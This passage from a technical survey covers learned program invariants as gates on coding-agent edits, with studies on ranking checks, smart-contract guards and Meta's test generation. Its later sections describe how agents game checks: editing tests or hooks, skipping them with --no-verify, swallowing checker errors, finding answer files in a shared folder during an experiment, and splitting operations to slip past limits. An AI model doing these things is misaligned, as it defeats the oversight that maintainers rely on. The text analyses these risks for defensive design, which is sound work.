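To get many labelled examples for training the network, Hellendoorn and colleagues ran 100 random samples of each project's tests, each containing 10% of the tests, and inferred invariants from each run. They labelled an invariant valid if it held in every run where its method appeared, and invalid if it held in only some. Suppose that 25 runs call a function that returns a number's absolute value. All 25 support the rule that the result is at least 0. In five of them, no test uses zero, so those runs also suggest that the result is at least 1. The second rule gets a score of 5/25 and is labelled invalid. False rules found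 this way look plausible, unlike randomly guessed ones.

The network takes as input the method's code with the invariant inserted and estimates the probability that the invariant is valid. Hellendoorn and colleagues measured its ranking with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen valid invariant scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

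| Model | AUC on the hand-labelled invariants |
|---|---|
| Full network | 83.0% |
| Same network without the method's code | 60.9% |
| Simpler network that reads code as a sequence of words | 60.0% |

An example from a logging library shows why giving the network the code helps. One method begins by checking whether a stream is null, which implies that it sometimes is, but Daikon inferred that it never is. The network without the code ranked this invariant in the top 20%, because most invariants of that form are true, while the full network ranked it in the bottom half.

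The 83% figure overstates what a gate would gain. It leaves out the invariants that the programmers had judged irrelevant, which the network never learned to recognise. It also measures how the invariants are ranked, while a gate's usefulness depends on how many of the top ones are true. The labels come from tests of a single version, so the network learned to predict which invariants more tests would contradict, which may differ from those that later commits would contradict. Replay results could supply labels based on later commits, though nobody appears to have trained a model on them.

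Later work has applied the idea to invariants generated by language models. *Ranking LLM-Generated Loop Invariants for Program Verification* (2023) presents iRank, which learns to rank correct loop invariants ahead of incorrect ones. A theorem prover then checks the candidates, so a bad ranking wastes time but can't let a false invariant through. Most repository rules lack this safeguard because no prover checks them.

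People asked to approve each invariant can misjudge many of them. Hellendoorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Staats and colleagues in which programmers misjudged 9% to 32% of correct invariants and 26% to 59% of incorrect ones.

### Ranking the rest

A project may have more plausible checks than it can enforce. At the misfire rate in the example, 20 checks would stay within the 2% limit, so a project with 500 plausible checks would have to choose the best 20.

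One way to choose is to count the separate tests, developers or bug fixes that support an invariant. This is a better measure than the number of calls, because ten thousand calls from one test may provide only one piece of evidence, as the counter example shows. The random test runs that Hellendoorn and colleagues used for training would also provide a simple score without a neural network. An invariant that is learned from more subsets of the tests depends less on any one test.

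A check with perfect support can still be useless, such as "this Boolean is true or false". Usefulness can be measured by testing whether checks detect artificial faults, called mutants. Degiovanni and colleagues seeded mutants that interacted with the changes in 39 commits, then tried to detect them with inferred assertions. Assertions whose truth the commit had changed detected 78.3% of the mutants on average. They were 58.3% more effective than other valid assertions, and fewer were needed to reach the same score. This suggests choosing checks that concern the code an agent is editing, although the experiment inferred its assertions after each commit, and a gate needs its checks beforehand.

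Ranking checks only by how many mutants they detect would favour strict checks, including false ones. The false euro rule, for instance, would detect every mutant that changes the currency. Ranking by support would instead favour weak rules that almost nothing could violate. A sensible order is to remove checks that fail replay, then prefer those that detect mutants the tests and other checks miss. Researchers have tested these signals separately, but apparently no one has published a comparison of rankings on agents' edits.

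Flaky tests, which pass or fail at random on the same code, can make any of these measurements unreliable. In one experiment, Arvan and colleagues used a tool called iDFlakies to find them, but it did not run successfully on 7 of the 13 projects they tried, so they had to exclude those 7.

Rerunning the tests is a simpler option. *Error Propagation Analysis for Multithreaded Programs* (2023) found that when several multithreaded programs were run repeatedly on the same input, the invariants inferred from them stopped changing within five runs. Rerunning therefore helps remove invariants that depend on thread timing, but five runs on one input don't show whether the remaining invariants hold for other inputs. Five runs will also miss most rare failures. A test that fails once in 100 runs has a 95% chance of passing five times in a row, and by the rule of three it takes about 300 clean runs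 to show that its failure rate is below 1%. A single test that fails 1% of the time would use up half of a gate's 2% false-alarm allowance.

### Agent-written history

Replay and rule mining both treat accepted commits as evidence of what a project's maintainers want. This reasoning becomes circular when agents write the commits. An agent introduces a habit or a bug, a maintainer merges it, a tool learns it as a rule, and the gate then requires it of the next agent.

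*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents in mid-October 2025. The share is probably higher now, since adoption was rising steeply. In some of these projects, agents had co-written most of the commits.

Agent commits can mislead a miner even when each one is acceptable. The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested nearly always made the same choices when they had no example to follow. A hundred commits from the same model may therefore repeat one default choice, which a miner that counts commits would count as strong support. Agent code can also cause a miner to drop a correct rule, as the faulty bulk refunds could in the payments service.

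One precaution is to ignore agent commits as evidence for or against a rule until a person has confirmed them, but this requires identifying them. Many agents add themselves as co-authors, but Robbes and colleagues found no marker on any commit in more than 40% of the projects that showed other signs of agent use. Some developers turn the signature off, and some instruction files tell the agent never to sign. Giving more weight to commits from before 2025 would reduce the influence of most agent work, but it would also mean relying on older rules. Robbes and colleagues recommend excluding agent contributions from studies of human developers, but they didn't measure how much agent commits distort learned rules, and no other published work appears to have done so.

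### Hostile history

Someone could also plant evidence on purpose. The published evaluations of the main rule-learning tools don't appear to include such attacks, so the risk has to be judged from how each tool works:

| Tool | What an attacker might need |
|---|---|
| ROSE | Three accepted commits that change the same two unrelated files |
| KNighter | One accepted commit that looks like a bug fix |
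| CommitDistill | One commit message that uses a word such as "must" or "never" |
| DesignHunter | A persuasive review comment, even if the contributor doesn't adopt it |
| Daikon or Oca | One accepted test that violates a true invariant, which removes it |

The first four attacks would teach a false rule, which could block good edits or steer an agent towards unsafe code. The last would delete a protection without visibly changing the program. A test could make an excessive refund, check only that the function returns, and pass review as a harmless addition. DesignHunter may be the easiest to attack, because anyone can comment on a pull request in many public projects, while the other attacks need a maintainer to accept a change.

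RepoNorm would be harder to mislead through old commits alone, since it accepts a rule only if current files support it. A project using the other tools could use evidence only from trusted contributors and ask for approval whenever a rule appears or disappears. Approval would stop some planted rules but not all, since the programmers in Staats and colleagues' experiment often accepted incorrect invariants.

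### Leaks from the future

An experiment that runs agents on past commits can give misleading results if the agent can see later commits. A normal clone of a repository contains its whole history, so an agent working on an old issue could find the commit that fixed it.

Fattha, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*, took unusual care to prevent this. They asked agents to identify the files that needed changing for 105 past issues in three Python projects. For each issue, they rebuilt the agent's working directory as a new repository with a single commit. They also restricted network access, blocked Git commands for most of the agents, and afterwards searched the logs for text from the real fixes.

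In 2,205 runs, the controls refused 159 actions, including 69 Git commands. Some of these were searches of the full history for a term from the issue. Fattha and colleagues found no case where an agent retrieved the fix from later history. But in 44 runs, agents searched a shared temporary folder, and in four of those the output included the researchers' files listing the correct answers. Fattha and colleagues fixed this and repeated the affected runs. Agents do look in such places, but the study doesn't show how much a leak would raise their scores.

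In an experiment on learned invariants, the learning tool needs the chosen commit and all earlier history, but no later commits, branches or tags. A single-commit repository would not be suitable because it removes the earlier history too. Review comments need the same cut-off date, which not all of SWE-Shield's constraints meet.

The model may also have memorized a fix from its training data. Fattha and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on issues from the Ansible project without access to the code. Its F1 score for naming the right files was 0.257 on issues from 2020 and 0.322 on issues from 2026, which postdate its training data. Memorization therefore gave no visible advantage on the older issues, but each period had only 19 issues, and the 2020 issues may have been harder. Using commits from after the training cut-off avoids this uncertainty.

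Task descriptions can also reveal the solution if the writer can see the fix. A model that could see the fix wrote 38 of the 105 descriptions. For these, Fattha and colleagues measured the share of functions, classes and settings changed by each fix that appeared in its description. The median was 10%, the same as for the issues whose text came from SWE-bench Pro. This measurement would also show whether the model-written tasks in *Learning to Commit* gave away parts of the solution.

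## Enforcing learned invariants on running programs and on agent edits

After choosing its invariants, a project must decide where to check them and what to do when one fails. Most of the evidence on enforcement comes from running programs, where researchers have used learned invariants to stop attacks and detect hidden faults.

### Repairing a program under attack

Perkins, Kim and colleagues, in *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (2009), present ClearView, which learns invariants with a version of Daikon and uses them to repair a program while it runs. It works on compiled Windows programs and doesn't need their source code. Its invariants are simple, such as "this length is at least 1" or "this call goes to one of the functions seen before". ClearView responds to an attack in five steps:

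1. A separate monitor detects a memory error or an illegal jump in the program, stops the program and records the location.
2. ClearView adds checks for the learned invariants near that location.
3. When the attack recurs, ClearView looks for invariants that hold in normal runs and fail during the attack.
4. It generates patches that force such an invariant to be true, for instance by changing a value or skipping a call.
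5. It tries the patches in turn and keeps one that lets the program survive.

One attack made the Firefox browser compute a negative length for a piece of text. The function that copied the text treated this length as a huge positive number and wrote far past the end of its memory. ClearView had learned that the length was always at least 1, so its patch set the length to 1, and Firefox kept running.

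DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid an outside company to test ClearView in 2008. Eleven engineers with full access to ClearView's source code attacked Firefox with ten exploits. ClearView stopped all ten and found working patches for seven during the exercise, in 4.9 minutes on average. It later patched two more, one after a change of settings and one after learning from more web pages. It did not patch the last, which involved a sum of several lengths, because Daikon had no template for such a sum.

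ClearView relied on monitors to stop the attacks and used the learned invariants only to help with repairs. That is also why the engineers could not trigger an unnecessary patch with any of 57 harmless web pages. A false invariant has no effect until a monitor detects a real failure, and ClearView discards patches that make the program crash. An edit gate usually has to rely on the learned invariants themselves to detect a problem, so false invariants matter more there.

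The preparation also favoured ClearView, because Perkins and colleagues had learned the invariants from twelve web pages chosen to exercise the parts of Firefox with known weaknesses. Loading those pages took 5.2 seconds normally and 1,600 seconds with learning switched on.

A gate can reject an agent's edit that violates an invariant, because an unmerged edit has no users yet. Forcing the invariant to be true would be a poor response, because the fault would stay in the code. In the payments service, for example, it might quietly reduce a refund to whatever remained of the original charge. Perkins and colleagues recommend this kind of repair for programs that must stay available and can tolerate slightly different results.

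### Guards learned from past transactions

Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often hold digital money, are a closer parallel. If a check inside a contract fails, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction. The blockchain also keeps every past transaction, so a tool can learn from a complete record of how people have used the contract.

In *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) built Trace2Inv, which learns guards for a smart contract by filling in 23 templates from its transaction history. For example, only users had ever called the withdrawal function of a Harvest Finance contract until an attacker called it from another contract, in an exploit that cost about $33.8 million. A learned guard that accepts calls only from users would have cancelled that transaction.

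Chen and colleagues tested Trace2Inv on 42 contracts and the 27 exploits used against them. They learned invariants from 70% of each contract's transactions and tested them on the rest. Users pay for computation in units called "gas".

| Guards | Exploits blocked (of 27) | Ordinary transactions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Only users may call the function | 15 | 0.2% |
| Limit on the amounts a call can move | 18 | 1.6% |
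| Limit on the gas supplied with a call | 18 | 2.4% |
| User-only rule, amount limit and limit on gas used | 23 | 3.99% |
| User-only rule, plus a block if a call breaks both the amount limit and a limit on repeated calls | 20 | 0.28% |

The paper's abstract gives the 23 exploits and the 0.28% rate together, but they come from different combinations. Both figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Chen and colleagues tested many combinations on the same exploits and reported the best ones.

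Trace2Inv's few well-chosen templates did far better than the general search used by an older tool, InvCon+. On the contracts where it worked, InvCon+ produced an average of 2,054 invariants per contract. Together, these invariants blocked three exploits but also 73.55% of ordinary transactions. Trace2Inv's combination of templates with few false alarms used about 12 invariants per contract.

Some guards work only until attackers know about them. The limit on supplied gas stopped 18 exploits, but in 17 of them the attacker could have changed the amount of gas and still made a similar profit. People can often get around limits on amounts by splitting a large transaction into smaller ones. An agent could do the same after reading an error message. If a check limits the size of each refund, the agent could issue two smaller refunds, though a check on the total would still catch them.

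*FLAMES*, a later system by Eshghie, Morello and colleagues (2025), trains a language model on 514,506 contract files to fill in missing checks. The model then proposes checks for a new contract without using that contract's own transactions. In the best configurations, its checks stopped 22 of 108 exploits while the contract still passed its functional tests. Without the extra training, the base model's checks did this for 16. About a third of the contracts with checks from the larger FLAMES model failed a functional test.

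Eshghie and colleagues emphasise that FLAMES needs no description of the vulnerability, but in the experiment they placed the checks at the known vulnerable locations. A project protecting its code in advance wouldn't know those locations.

### When a correct idea is too strict

In *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026) wrote invariants by hand that stopped all 28 past attacks in their collection. This was partly by design, since they included an attack only if they found an invariant that stopped it. They found none for another 25 attacks, allowing up to eight hours for each.

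They then looked for the same 28 invariants in the output of three automatic tools. FLAMES produced two, and InvCon and InvCon+ produced none. The tools rarely found the rule that an informed person would have written, though a tool might have stopped some attacks with a different invariant, which this comparison would miss. The comparison also did not include Trace2Inv.

Bobadilla and colleagues also replayed 108,637 past transactions with the handwritten checks in place. The outcome stayed the same for 98.3% of transactions and changed for 1,526 (1.4%). But two busy contracts accounted for about 93% of the transactions and only four of the changed outcomes. Across the other contracts, the checks changed about 19% of outcomes.

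Some of these changes were desirable, because the checks also stopped earlier attacks and misuse. But 969 of the 1,526 came from contracts whose new rule was too strict. One rule let only a project's governing account call one function. It rejected 88 of 93 past calls, all from a bot that did routine work for the project. Another required a price to stay within 10% of a reference value and changed the outcome of 41 of 49 past calls, mostly ordinary price checks during volatile periods. The people who wrote these rules had studied the contract and the attack, so a tool with less information could easily make similar mistakes.

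The replay method would be useful for code edits. For every transaction, Bobadilla and colleagues first ran the unmodified contract to confirm that it reproduced the recorded result, and then compared it with the version that contained the check. They marked the 296 cases that failed the first step as inconclusive. An edit gate could likewise run its checks before the agent edits the code and set aside any that already fail.

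### Invariants that move between programs

ClearView and the contract guards protect code that stays the same while its inputs vary. An agent changes the code, so the function an invariant refers to may disappear, or new code may bypass that function.

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, a tool that monitors programs that train AI models. TrainCheck partly avoids this problem because its invariants refer to calls and data in shared software libraries, so it can learn them from well-tested example programs and apply them to a different program.

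A fault in the training of BLOOM-176B, a large language model, motivated the work. Most of the model was split across 384 GPUs, but some small parts were copied to several GPUs, and those copies should have stayed identical. A bug made them diverge, and the developers noticed only after ten days because the usual measures of progress looked normal.

The invariant that the copies must match does not hold for the parts that were split, so TrainCheck also learns a precondition for each invariant. Here, the precondition is a setting that marks the copied parts. RepoNorm's written norms include a condition for the same reason.

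Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real faults that had caused no visible error. According to the University of Michigan (2025), TrainCheck detected 18 of them within a single training iteration, while existing methods detected two. TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs, all of which developers confirmed.

A coding agent could easily introduce some faults of this kind. Jiang and colleagues describe one program that lacked the first line of this simplified loop:

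```python
for batch in data:
    optimizer.zero_grad()      # clear the previous adjustments
    loss(model(batch)).backward()
    optimizer.step()
```

Without that line, the program adds each batch's adjustments to the old ones, but it still runs and the model still changes. An ordering invariant tied to the library's functions would apply to any training loop an agent wrote, including one in a new file. For the same reason, the payments service should attach its refund limit to something every refund has to pass through, such as the database.

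### Five places to check an edit

A project can check an agent's work at several points between the first edit and full release. Later checks can observe more of the program's behaviour, but they take longer and leave the agent more work to redo. The times below are rough because they vary by project.

| Place | Suitable checks | Effect of a failure | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each file write | Structural rules about one file | The agent gets a message and continues | Seconds |
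| Before a commit | Structural and change rules | Git refuses the commit | Seconds to a minute |
| Local test run | Value and ordering rules for the affected code | A test fails | Minutes |
| Continuous integration | Every check, with generated inputs | The project can't merge the change | Minutes to hours |
| Limited release | Value and ordering rules on real use | The program cancels the operation, and operators withdraw the release | Hours to days |

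**After each file write**, a harness hook can run a fast script and return its message to the model. This is too early to check rules about complete changes, because the agent hasn't finished its work. But the hook can immediately check a rule that the interface layer never imports the database, because no later edit would make the import acceptable.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product in which OpenAI relies heavily on structural rules. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote all of the product's code, about a million lines, over five months. Each part of the application has fixed layers, and custom linters (programs that check source code without running it) reject any dependency between layers that the design doesn't allow. Other linters limit file sizes and enforce naming and logging conventions.

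The engineers write the linters' error messages as repair instructions, because the message goes straight into the agent's context. For the import rule, a useful message might be:

```text
interface/profile_page.py imports storage.database.
The interface layer must not use the database directly.
Call a function in services/ instead, or add one there.
```

The rules come from people's experience with the project, so this is a manual version of learning from history. According to Lopopolo, the team turns review comments, refactorings and reported bugs into documentation or tooling, and turns a rule into code when documentation isn't enough. Lopopolo doesn't report how many violations the linters stopped or whether they reduced faults, so the post shows that the approach is workable but not how well it works.

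A Git hook can examine the whole change before a commit. The fluid-dynamics project and the single-repository case study described earlier both run checks at this point. Agents sometimes commit unfinished work to save it, so a project might apply rules that assume a complete change only when the agent proposes the change for merging.

Value and ordering invariants can be checked during the test run, but the overhead varies greatly between systems, as it did with FlyCatcher's checkers. An agent may run the tests many times during a task, so a harness could run only the tests and checks that involve the changed code, and leave the full set for later.

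In continuous integration, the project's own servers can run every check on a clean copy of the change, compare the results with those for the old code, and spend longer testing with generated inputs. The agent doesn't control these machines, so they are a better place than its workspace to make the final decision on the change.

Strict gates can also slow a project down. Lopopolo's team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in those five months and kept very few checks that block merging. When a test fails at random, the team often fixes it later instead of stopping work. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce changes this quickly, correcting a mistake takes little effort and waiting holds up too much work, but adds that the policy would be irresponsible in a project where changes arrive more slowly. The argument also depends on how much harm a mistake can do. OpenAI's product had internal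 users and a few outside testers, and a bad layout there is easy to correct, whereas a payments company may not get an excessive refund back.

A project can first release a new version to a small share of its users. Their use may reach code that no test covers, as real use did for the contract guards. A check in the program can cancel the operation, much as a blockchain cancels a transaction, provided the check runs before the program sends any money.

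A small release can still miss rare faults. If one request in 10,000 would break an invariant, a release that handles 5,000 requests has about a 39% chance of receiving at least one such request. The overhead for users also varies. Chen and colleagues estimate that optimised versions of their best guards would add less than 0.7% to the gas used by four contracts, while ClearView's full set of monitors tripled Firefox's page-loading time.

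### The refund edit, step by step

The hypothetical payments service shows how these pieces fit together. Its existing refund function contains the guard from the old bug fix:

```python
def refund(db, purchase, amount):
    if db.refunded(purchase) + amount > purchase.charge:
        raise RefundTooLarge
    db.add_refund(purchase, amount)
```

Here `db.refunded` adds up the refunds recorded for a purchase, including any from the current request. The service saves all of a request's changes together at the end, or none of them if an error stops the request.

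An invariant that Oca learned for `refund` would miss any new code that doesn't call it, so a developer moves the limit to the database layer, which runs this checker before every save:

```python
def check_refund_limit(db):
    for purchase in db.purchases_with_new_refunds():
        total = db.refunded(purchase)
        if total > purchase.charge:
            record_violation("refund-limit", purchase, total)
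            raise RefundLimitBroken
```

The agent now adds bulk refunds:

```diff
+def refund_many(db, orders):
+    for purchase, amount in orders:
+        db.add_refund(purchase, amount)
```

The old tests never call `refund_many`, so the checker reports no violations. This result looks the same as a pass unless the gate also records which code ran. The gate should therefore report that no test ran the new function and treat this as missing evidence.

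Suppose the agent then adds a test that refunds 20 on each of two purchases, both charged at 100. The test runs the new function and the checker, but both totals are within the limit. The test would satisfy a requirement that tests run every new line, but the fault would remain.

Generated inputs can expose it. This test creates 100 random batches:

```python
def test_random_bulk_refunds():
    for _ in range(100):
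        db = new_test_database()
        purchases = [db.purchase(charge=100), db.purchase(charge=100)]
        orders = [(choice(purchases), randint(1, 100)) for _ in range(3)]
        try:
            refund_many(db, orders)
            db.save()
        except RefundTooLarge:
            pass                    # the program correctly refused
```

The test accepts a refusal and otherwise relies on the checker, so it doesn't need to predict the right result for each batch. Someone still has to write the code that calls `refund_many` with sensible arguments, but a language model could do this for each new function.

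The test is more likely to reveal the fault when it chooses from a small set of purchases. With two purchases and three orders, at least two orders always concern the same purchase, and about 59% of batches exceed a limit. With 1,000 purchases, the same one would rarely come up twice, so only about one batch in 660 would exceed a limit, and 100 batches would have about a 14% chance of revealing the fault.

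One failing batch might refund 60 on purchase A, 20 on purchase B and another 70 on purchase A:

| Step | Total refunds on A | Total refunds on B |
|---|---|---|
| Add 60 to A | 60 | 0 |
| Add 20 to B | 60 | 20 |
| Add 70 to A | 130 | 20 |
| Save | Violation: the charge was 100 | Within the limit |

The gate rejects the edit and returns a message:

```text
Check failed: refund-limit
Rule: total refunds on a purchase must not exceed its charge.
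Found: purchase A has a charge of 100 and refunds of 130.
Caused by: refund_many in services/refunds.py
Reproduce with: refund_many(db, [(A, 60), (B, 20), (A, 70)])
Background: the bug fix that added the guard in refund()
```

The reproducible input lets the agent confirm the fault and test its repair. The link to the old fix helps the agent understand why the rule exists. Models can often use specific failures well, as FlyCatcher's repair loop showed. But the model in that loop was repairing short checkers it had written itself until the tests passed, so the result doesn't show how often an agent would correct a faulty design.

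A tempting repair is to check every order first and write the refunds afterwards:

```python
def refund_many(db, orders):
    for purchase, amount in orders:
        if db.refunded(purchase) + amount > purchase.charge:
            raise RefundTooLarge
    for purchase, amount in orders:
        db.add_refund(purchase, amount)
```

This version would pass a test with a single refund of 130. It still accepts the batch above, because it approves both 60 and 70 before recording either. The gate would reject it when it reran the failing batch. A correct second attempt uses the existing function:

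```python
def refund_many(db, orders):
    for purchase, amount in orders:
        refund(db, purchase, amount)
```

Now the guard counts the first refund on purchase A before it checks the second. The second raises `RefundTooLarge`, and the service saves nothing from the batch. The gate should then rerun the functional tests and generate new batches, so that an agent can't pass by treating the reported batch as a special case. The task's requirements, not the learned invariant, determine whether the valid refund on purchase B should have gone through.

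A structural rule that forbids any function except `refund` from calling `db.add_refund` could have caught the first version without running the code. But it would also reject a correct function that processed thousands of refunds in one database operation. This is the same mistake as letting only one account call a contract's function. It might be better to respond to a violation of such a rule by generating more inputs than by refusing the edit.

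### Keeping the checks out of the agent's reach

Coding agents sometimes make tests pass by changing the tests, or by satisfying them without doing the task. An agent that can edit the checker for a learned invariant can get around the invariant in the same ways, perhaps because it sincerely concludes that the rule is out of date.

A check in the agent's own workspace can't guarantee enforcement. Anyone can skip Git's pre-commit hook with `--no-verify`, and an agent that can run commands may also be able to edit the hook. Local checks are still useful for quick feedback, but the final check should run on a machine the agent can't control.

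That machine should take the checkers and the gate's settings from the last accepted version of the project, or from a separate repository, and ignore any copies in the agent's change. It should run the old tests as well as the agent's new ones. Otherwise the agent could delete the only test that triggers a checker, and the checker would pass because it never ran. Some tasks require changes to old tests, which a person should approve separately.

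The baseline, the invariants learned before the edit, needs the same protection. If the gate relearned its invariants from the agent's version, one new test that makes an excessive refund, like the planted test described earlier, could remove the refund limit. A project can update its invariants after accepting a change, but not while deciding whether to accept it.

Even a protected checker can lose its effect if it runs inside the program it is checking. An agent might add this code to stop minor database errors from interrupting a batch:

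```python
try:
    db.save()
except Exception:
    pass
```

In Python, this also hides the checker's `RefundLimitBroken` error, so the test passes. The checker above therefore records the violation before it raises the error, and the gate should read that record as well as the test results. The record should go to a separate process, because the tested program might overwrite an ordinary file. For rules about stored data, another program can also inspect the database after each test.

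OpenAI's project gives its agents much more freedom. According to Lopopolo, Codex wrote the linters, the tests and the continuous-integration settings, and it often merges its own pull requests. People may review a change but don't have to. The team also runs regular background tasks in which agents look for code that departs from its rules and propose fixes. These tasks can catch mistakes that reach the code, but Lopopolo doesn't describe anything that would stop an agent from weakening a check it had failed.

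A project can limit this freedom without having a person review every edit. A commentary on Lopopolo's post, also called *Harness Engineering*, argues that a good harness should direct people's attention to where it matters most. Changes to the checks are a strong candidate because they are much rarer than ordinary edits, and one bad change can affect every later edit. An agent could still propose a new checker or a correction to an old one, but a person would approve it before the gate used it.

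## Telling a broken invariant from an intended change

Anyone who approves changes to a project's checks has to decide whether a violation is a bug or an intended change. A learned invariant describes only how the program has behaved, and people often ask an agent to change that behavior.

### What a violation can mean

Suppose a check passes on the old code and fails after an agent's edit. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, list the possible explanations for a test in this position. They depend on an oracle, which is whatever settles what the program should do, such as a specification or a developer's judgement. The same explanations apply to an invariant:

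| Old behaviour | New behaviour | What happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The edit broke something (a regression) | Keep the invariant and fix the edit |
| Right | Right | The program's behaviour changed legitimately | Update the invariant |
| Wrong | Right | The edit fixed a bug that the invariant had recorded | Retire the invariant |
| Wrong | Wrong | The edit exposed a fault that other code had hidden | Retire the invariant and fix the code |

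The gate gets the same result in all four cases, a pass followed by a failure. An invariant that was always too broad, such as the rule that every sale is in euros, also fails when the old and new behaviour are both right.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) calls a generated test "fault-enforcing" if it passes on faulty code and fails on the corrected version. An invariant learned from faulty code can have the same effect, missing the fault and then raising a false alarm when someone fixes it.

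### Five responses to one changed identifier

The task manager that Zhu and colleagues built for their experiments provides a small case. If its endpoints all return a task's identifier as a number, a tool could learn this check:

```python
def check_task_id(response):
    assert isinstance(response["id"], int)
```

The check fails on an agent's edit because a response contains `"7"` instead of `7`. This could have happened in several ways:

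- The task asked for a new endpoint that returns identifiers as strings, perhaps because JavaScript can't represent very large whole numbers exactly.
- The task asked only for a new endpoint, but the agent also changed a shared function, and the existing endpoints now return strings. A client program that looks for the task whose identifier equals 7 no longer finds it.
- An old endpoint for exporting tasks has always returned strings. No test had called it until the agent added one.

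Blocking the edit is right only if the agent changed the shared function. Otherwise, the block rejects good work, and the agent may look for code that satisfies both the task and the check, such as code that returns a numeric `id` and an extra `id_text` field. The check would accept this, but every client would then have two identifiers.

A warning lets all three edits through, so it prevents damage only if the agent acts on it. In Yu and colleagues' study, agents often violated design constraints they had been given.

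The gate could instead require the agent to justify the violation by quoting the part of the task that calls for it. A program can confirm that the quotation appears in the task. For example, Zhu and colleagues' instruction "Serialize task identifiers as strings in the new endpoint" justifies a string in the new endpoint but not in the existing ones. For the export endpoint, the agent could point to the old line of code that returns a string. A person or a second model still has to judge whether the evidence covers the violation, because an agent can quote a real sentence that has little to do with it.

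Asking a person works best when the question describes the behaviour: "The existing task endpoints used to return identifiers as numbers and now return them as text. Is this intended?" Someone who knows the project may be able to answer without reading the check or the test.

The last option is to narrow the invariant so that it allows the new behaviour only where the task requires it:

```python
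TEXT_IDS = {"GET /projects/<id>/tasks/<id>"}

def check_task_id(endpoint, response):
    expected = str if endpoint in TEXT_IDS else int
    assert isinstance(response["id"], expected)
```

This accepts the requested endpoint and still protects the others. If the gate narrowed the invariant after every violation, though, it would also excuse the damage to the existing endpoints. A looser version could ignore the type and check only that the response identifies the right task:

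```python
assert str(response["id"]) == str(task.id)
```

The hidden tests in Zhu and colleagues' experiment use this approach. It suits projects where the format doesn't matter, but it can't detect that a client has stopped working.

These responses work better together. The gate can hold the edit and prompt the agent to undo or justify the change. If the task clearly calls for the new behaviour, the gate can allow it for that endpoint alone. A person then needs to review only the unclear cases.

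### Who can retire an invariant

Harman and colleagues suggest that, for practical purposes, a change's author, which may be a machine, can decide whether a test failure matters. This is risky when the author is a coding agent. An agent that has misunderstood the task will probably judge the violation based on the same misunderstanding, and it may not know why the old behaviour exists.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows that an agent can easily lose that knowledge. Ten models worked through 280 chains of up to 20 requests, with each chain building on one codebase. In 1,251 cases classed as regressions, an edit broke a protected test. In 1,111 of these (89%), the broken tests included some from an earlier request in the same chain. In those cases, the agent had written the working behaviour itself, but it no longer had access to that conversation and had never seen the tests.

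The person who requested an edit can allow it to depart from an invariant, because they know what they asked for. Retiring the invariant affects every later edit, so the maintainers of the code that relies on it should make that decision. For example, someone who asks for string identifiers may not know that a mobile app compares them as numbers.

If an agent proposes retiring an invariant, it should supply the commit that introduced the behaviour and list the code that depends on that behaviour. The project should record who approved the retirement and why. Without that record, a tool that learns from the same tests would propose the invariant again.

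An invariant can also disappear without anyone deciding to retire it. Harman and colleagues treat a test as retired when a change removes the tested feature and the test no longer compiles. If an edit gate automatically retired invariants the same way, an agent could drop all of a function's invariants, even accidentally, by renaming the function. The gate should hold such an edit until a person confirms the removal or attaches the invariants to the new name.

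### Meta's tests for a single change

Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, has tried to separate intended from unintended changes in its own code. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system that writes new tests for each risky change before it goes into the codebase:

1. A separate program selects the changes most likely to cause a serious failure.
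2. A language model infers the purpose of the change from its code, title and summary, and lists ways in which the work could go wrong.
3. For each risk, the model writes a faulty version of the old code and a test that passes on the old code and fails on the faulty version.
4. The system runs these tests on the real change. A failure shows that behaviour has changed.
5. Fixed rules and language models estimate whether the difference was intended.

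Becker and colleagues compared this method with three others. One leaves out the purpose of the change and treats the change as if it were faulty. The other two write tests from the old code, without information about the change.

| Basis for the tests | Tests that passed before the change and failed after it | Changes with at least one such test |
|---|---|---|
| Old code only | 89 of 4,499 (2.0%) | 43 of 1,185 (3.6%) |
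| Old code and artificial faults | 6 of 754 (0.8%) | 5 of 322 (1.6%) |
| The change, treated as faulty | 41 of 1,621 (2.5%) | 26 of 654 (4.0%) |
| The change and its inferred purpose | 52 of 811 (6.4%) | 49 of 617 (7.9%) |

The tests written from the old code most closely resemble learned invariants, because they record existing behaviour without accounting for the change. They failed on only 1.6% or 3.6% of changes, but each change had an average of just two to four tests. A gate that checks hundreds of invariants could raise alarms more often.

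Most of the failures were false alarms, so the system filters them using fixed rules that look for known patterns. It treats a failure as a probable false alarm if the test failed because the test server broke, or because the test expects one function to call another a certain number of times. It treats a difference as suspicious if the change was only supposed to tidy the code or add something new.

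These rules conflict for the identifier. A change that only adds an endpoint shouldn't affect existing ones, so the type mismatch suggests a regression. But the rules also rate a type mismatch as very likely to be a false alarm, because developers often change types on purpose, and a false-alarm pattern practically rules a test out. The system might therefore discard the test that revealed the regression.

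The language models receive the failing test, its output, the code change and the inferred purpose. Several models each rate the likelihood of an unexpected bug as high, medium or low, and the system takes the median rating. It calculates another score from how confidently one model, Llama 3.3, answers yes or no.

Becker and colleagues discarded the failures with the lowest scores, which reduced the number that people had to review by about 70%. They report that more than 98% of the failures the models rejected were false alarms, but point out that almost all the failures were false alarms, so a filter that rejected everything would score about as well. They believe the filter lost no real bugs, but they don't report a measured miss rate.

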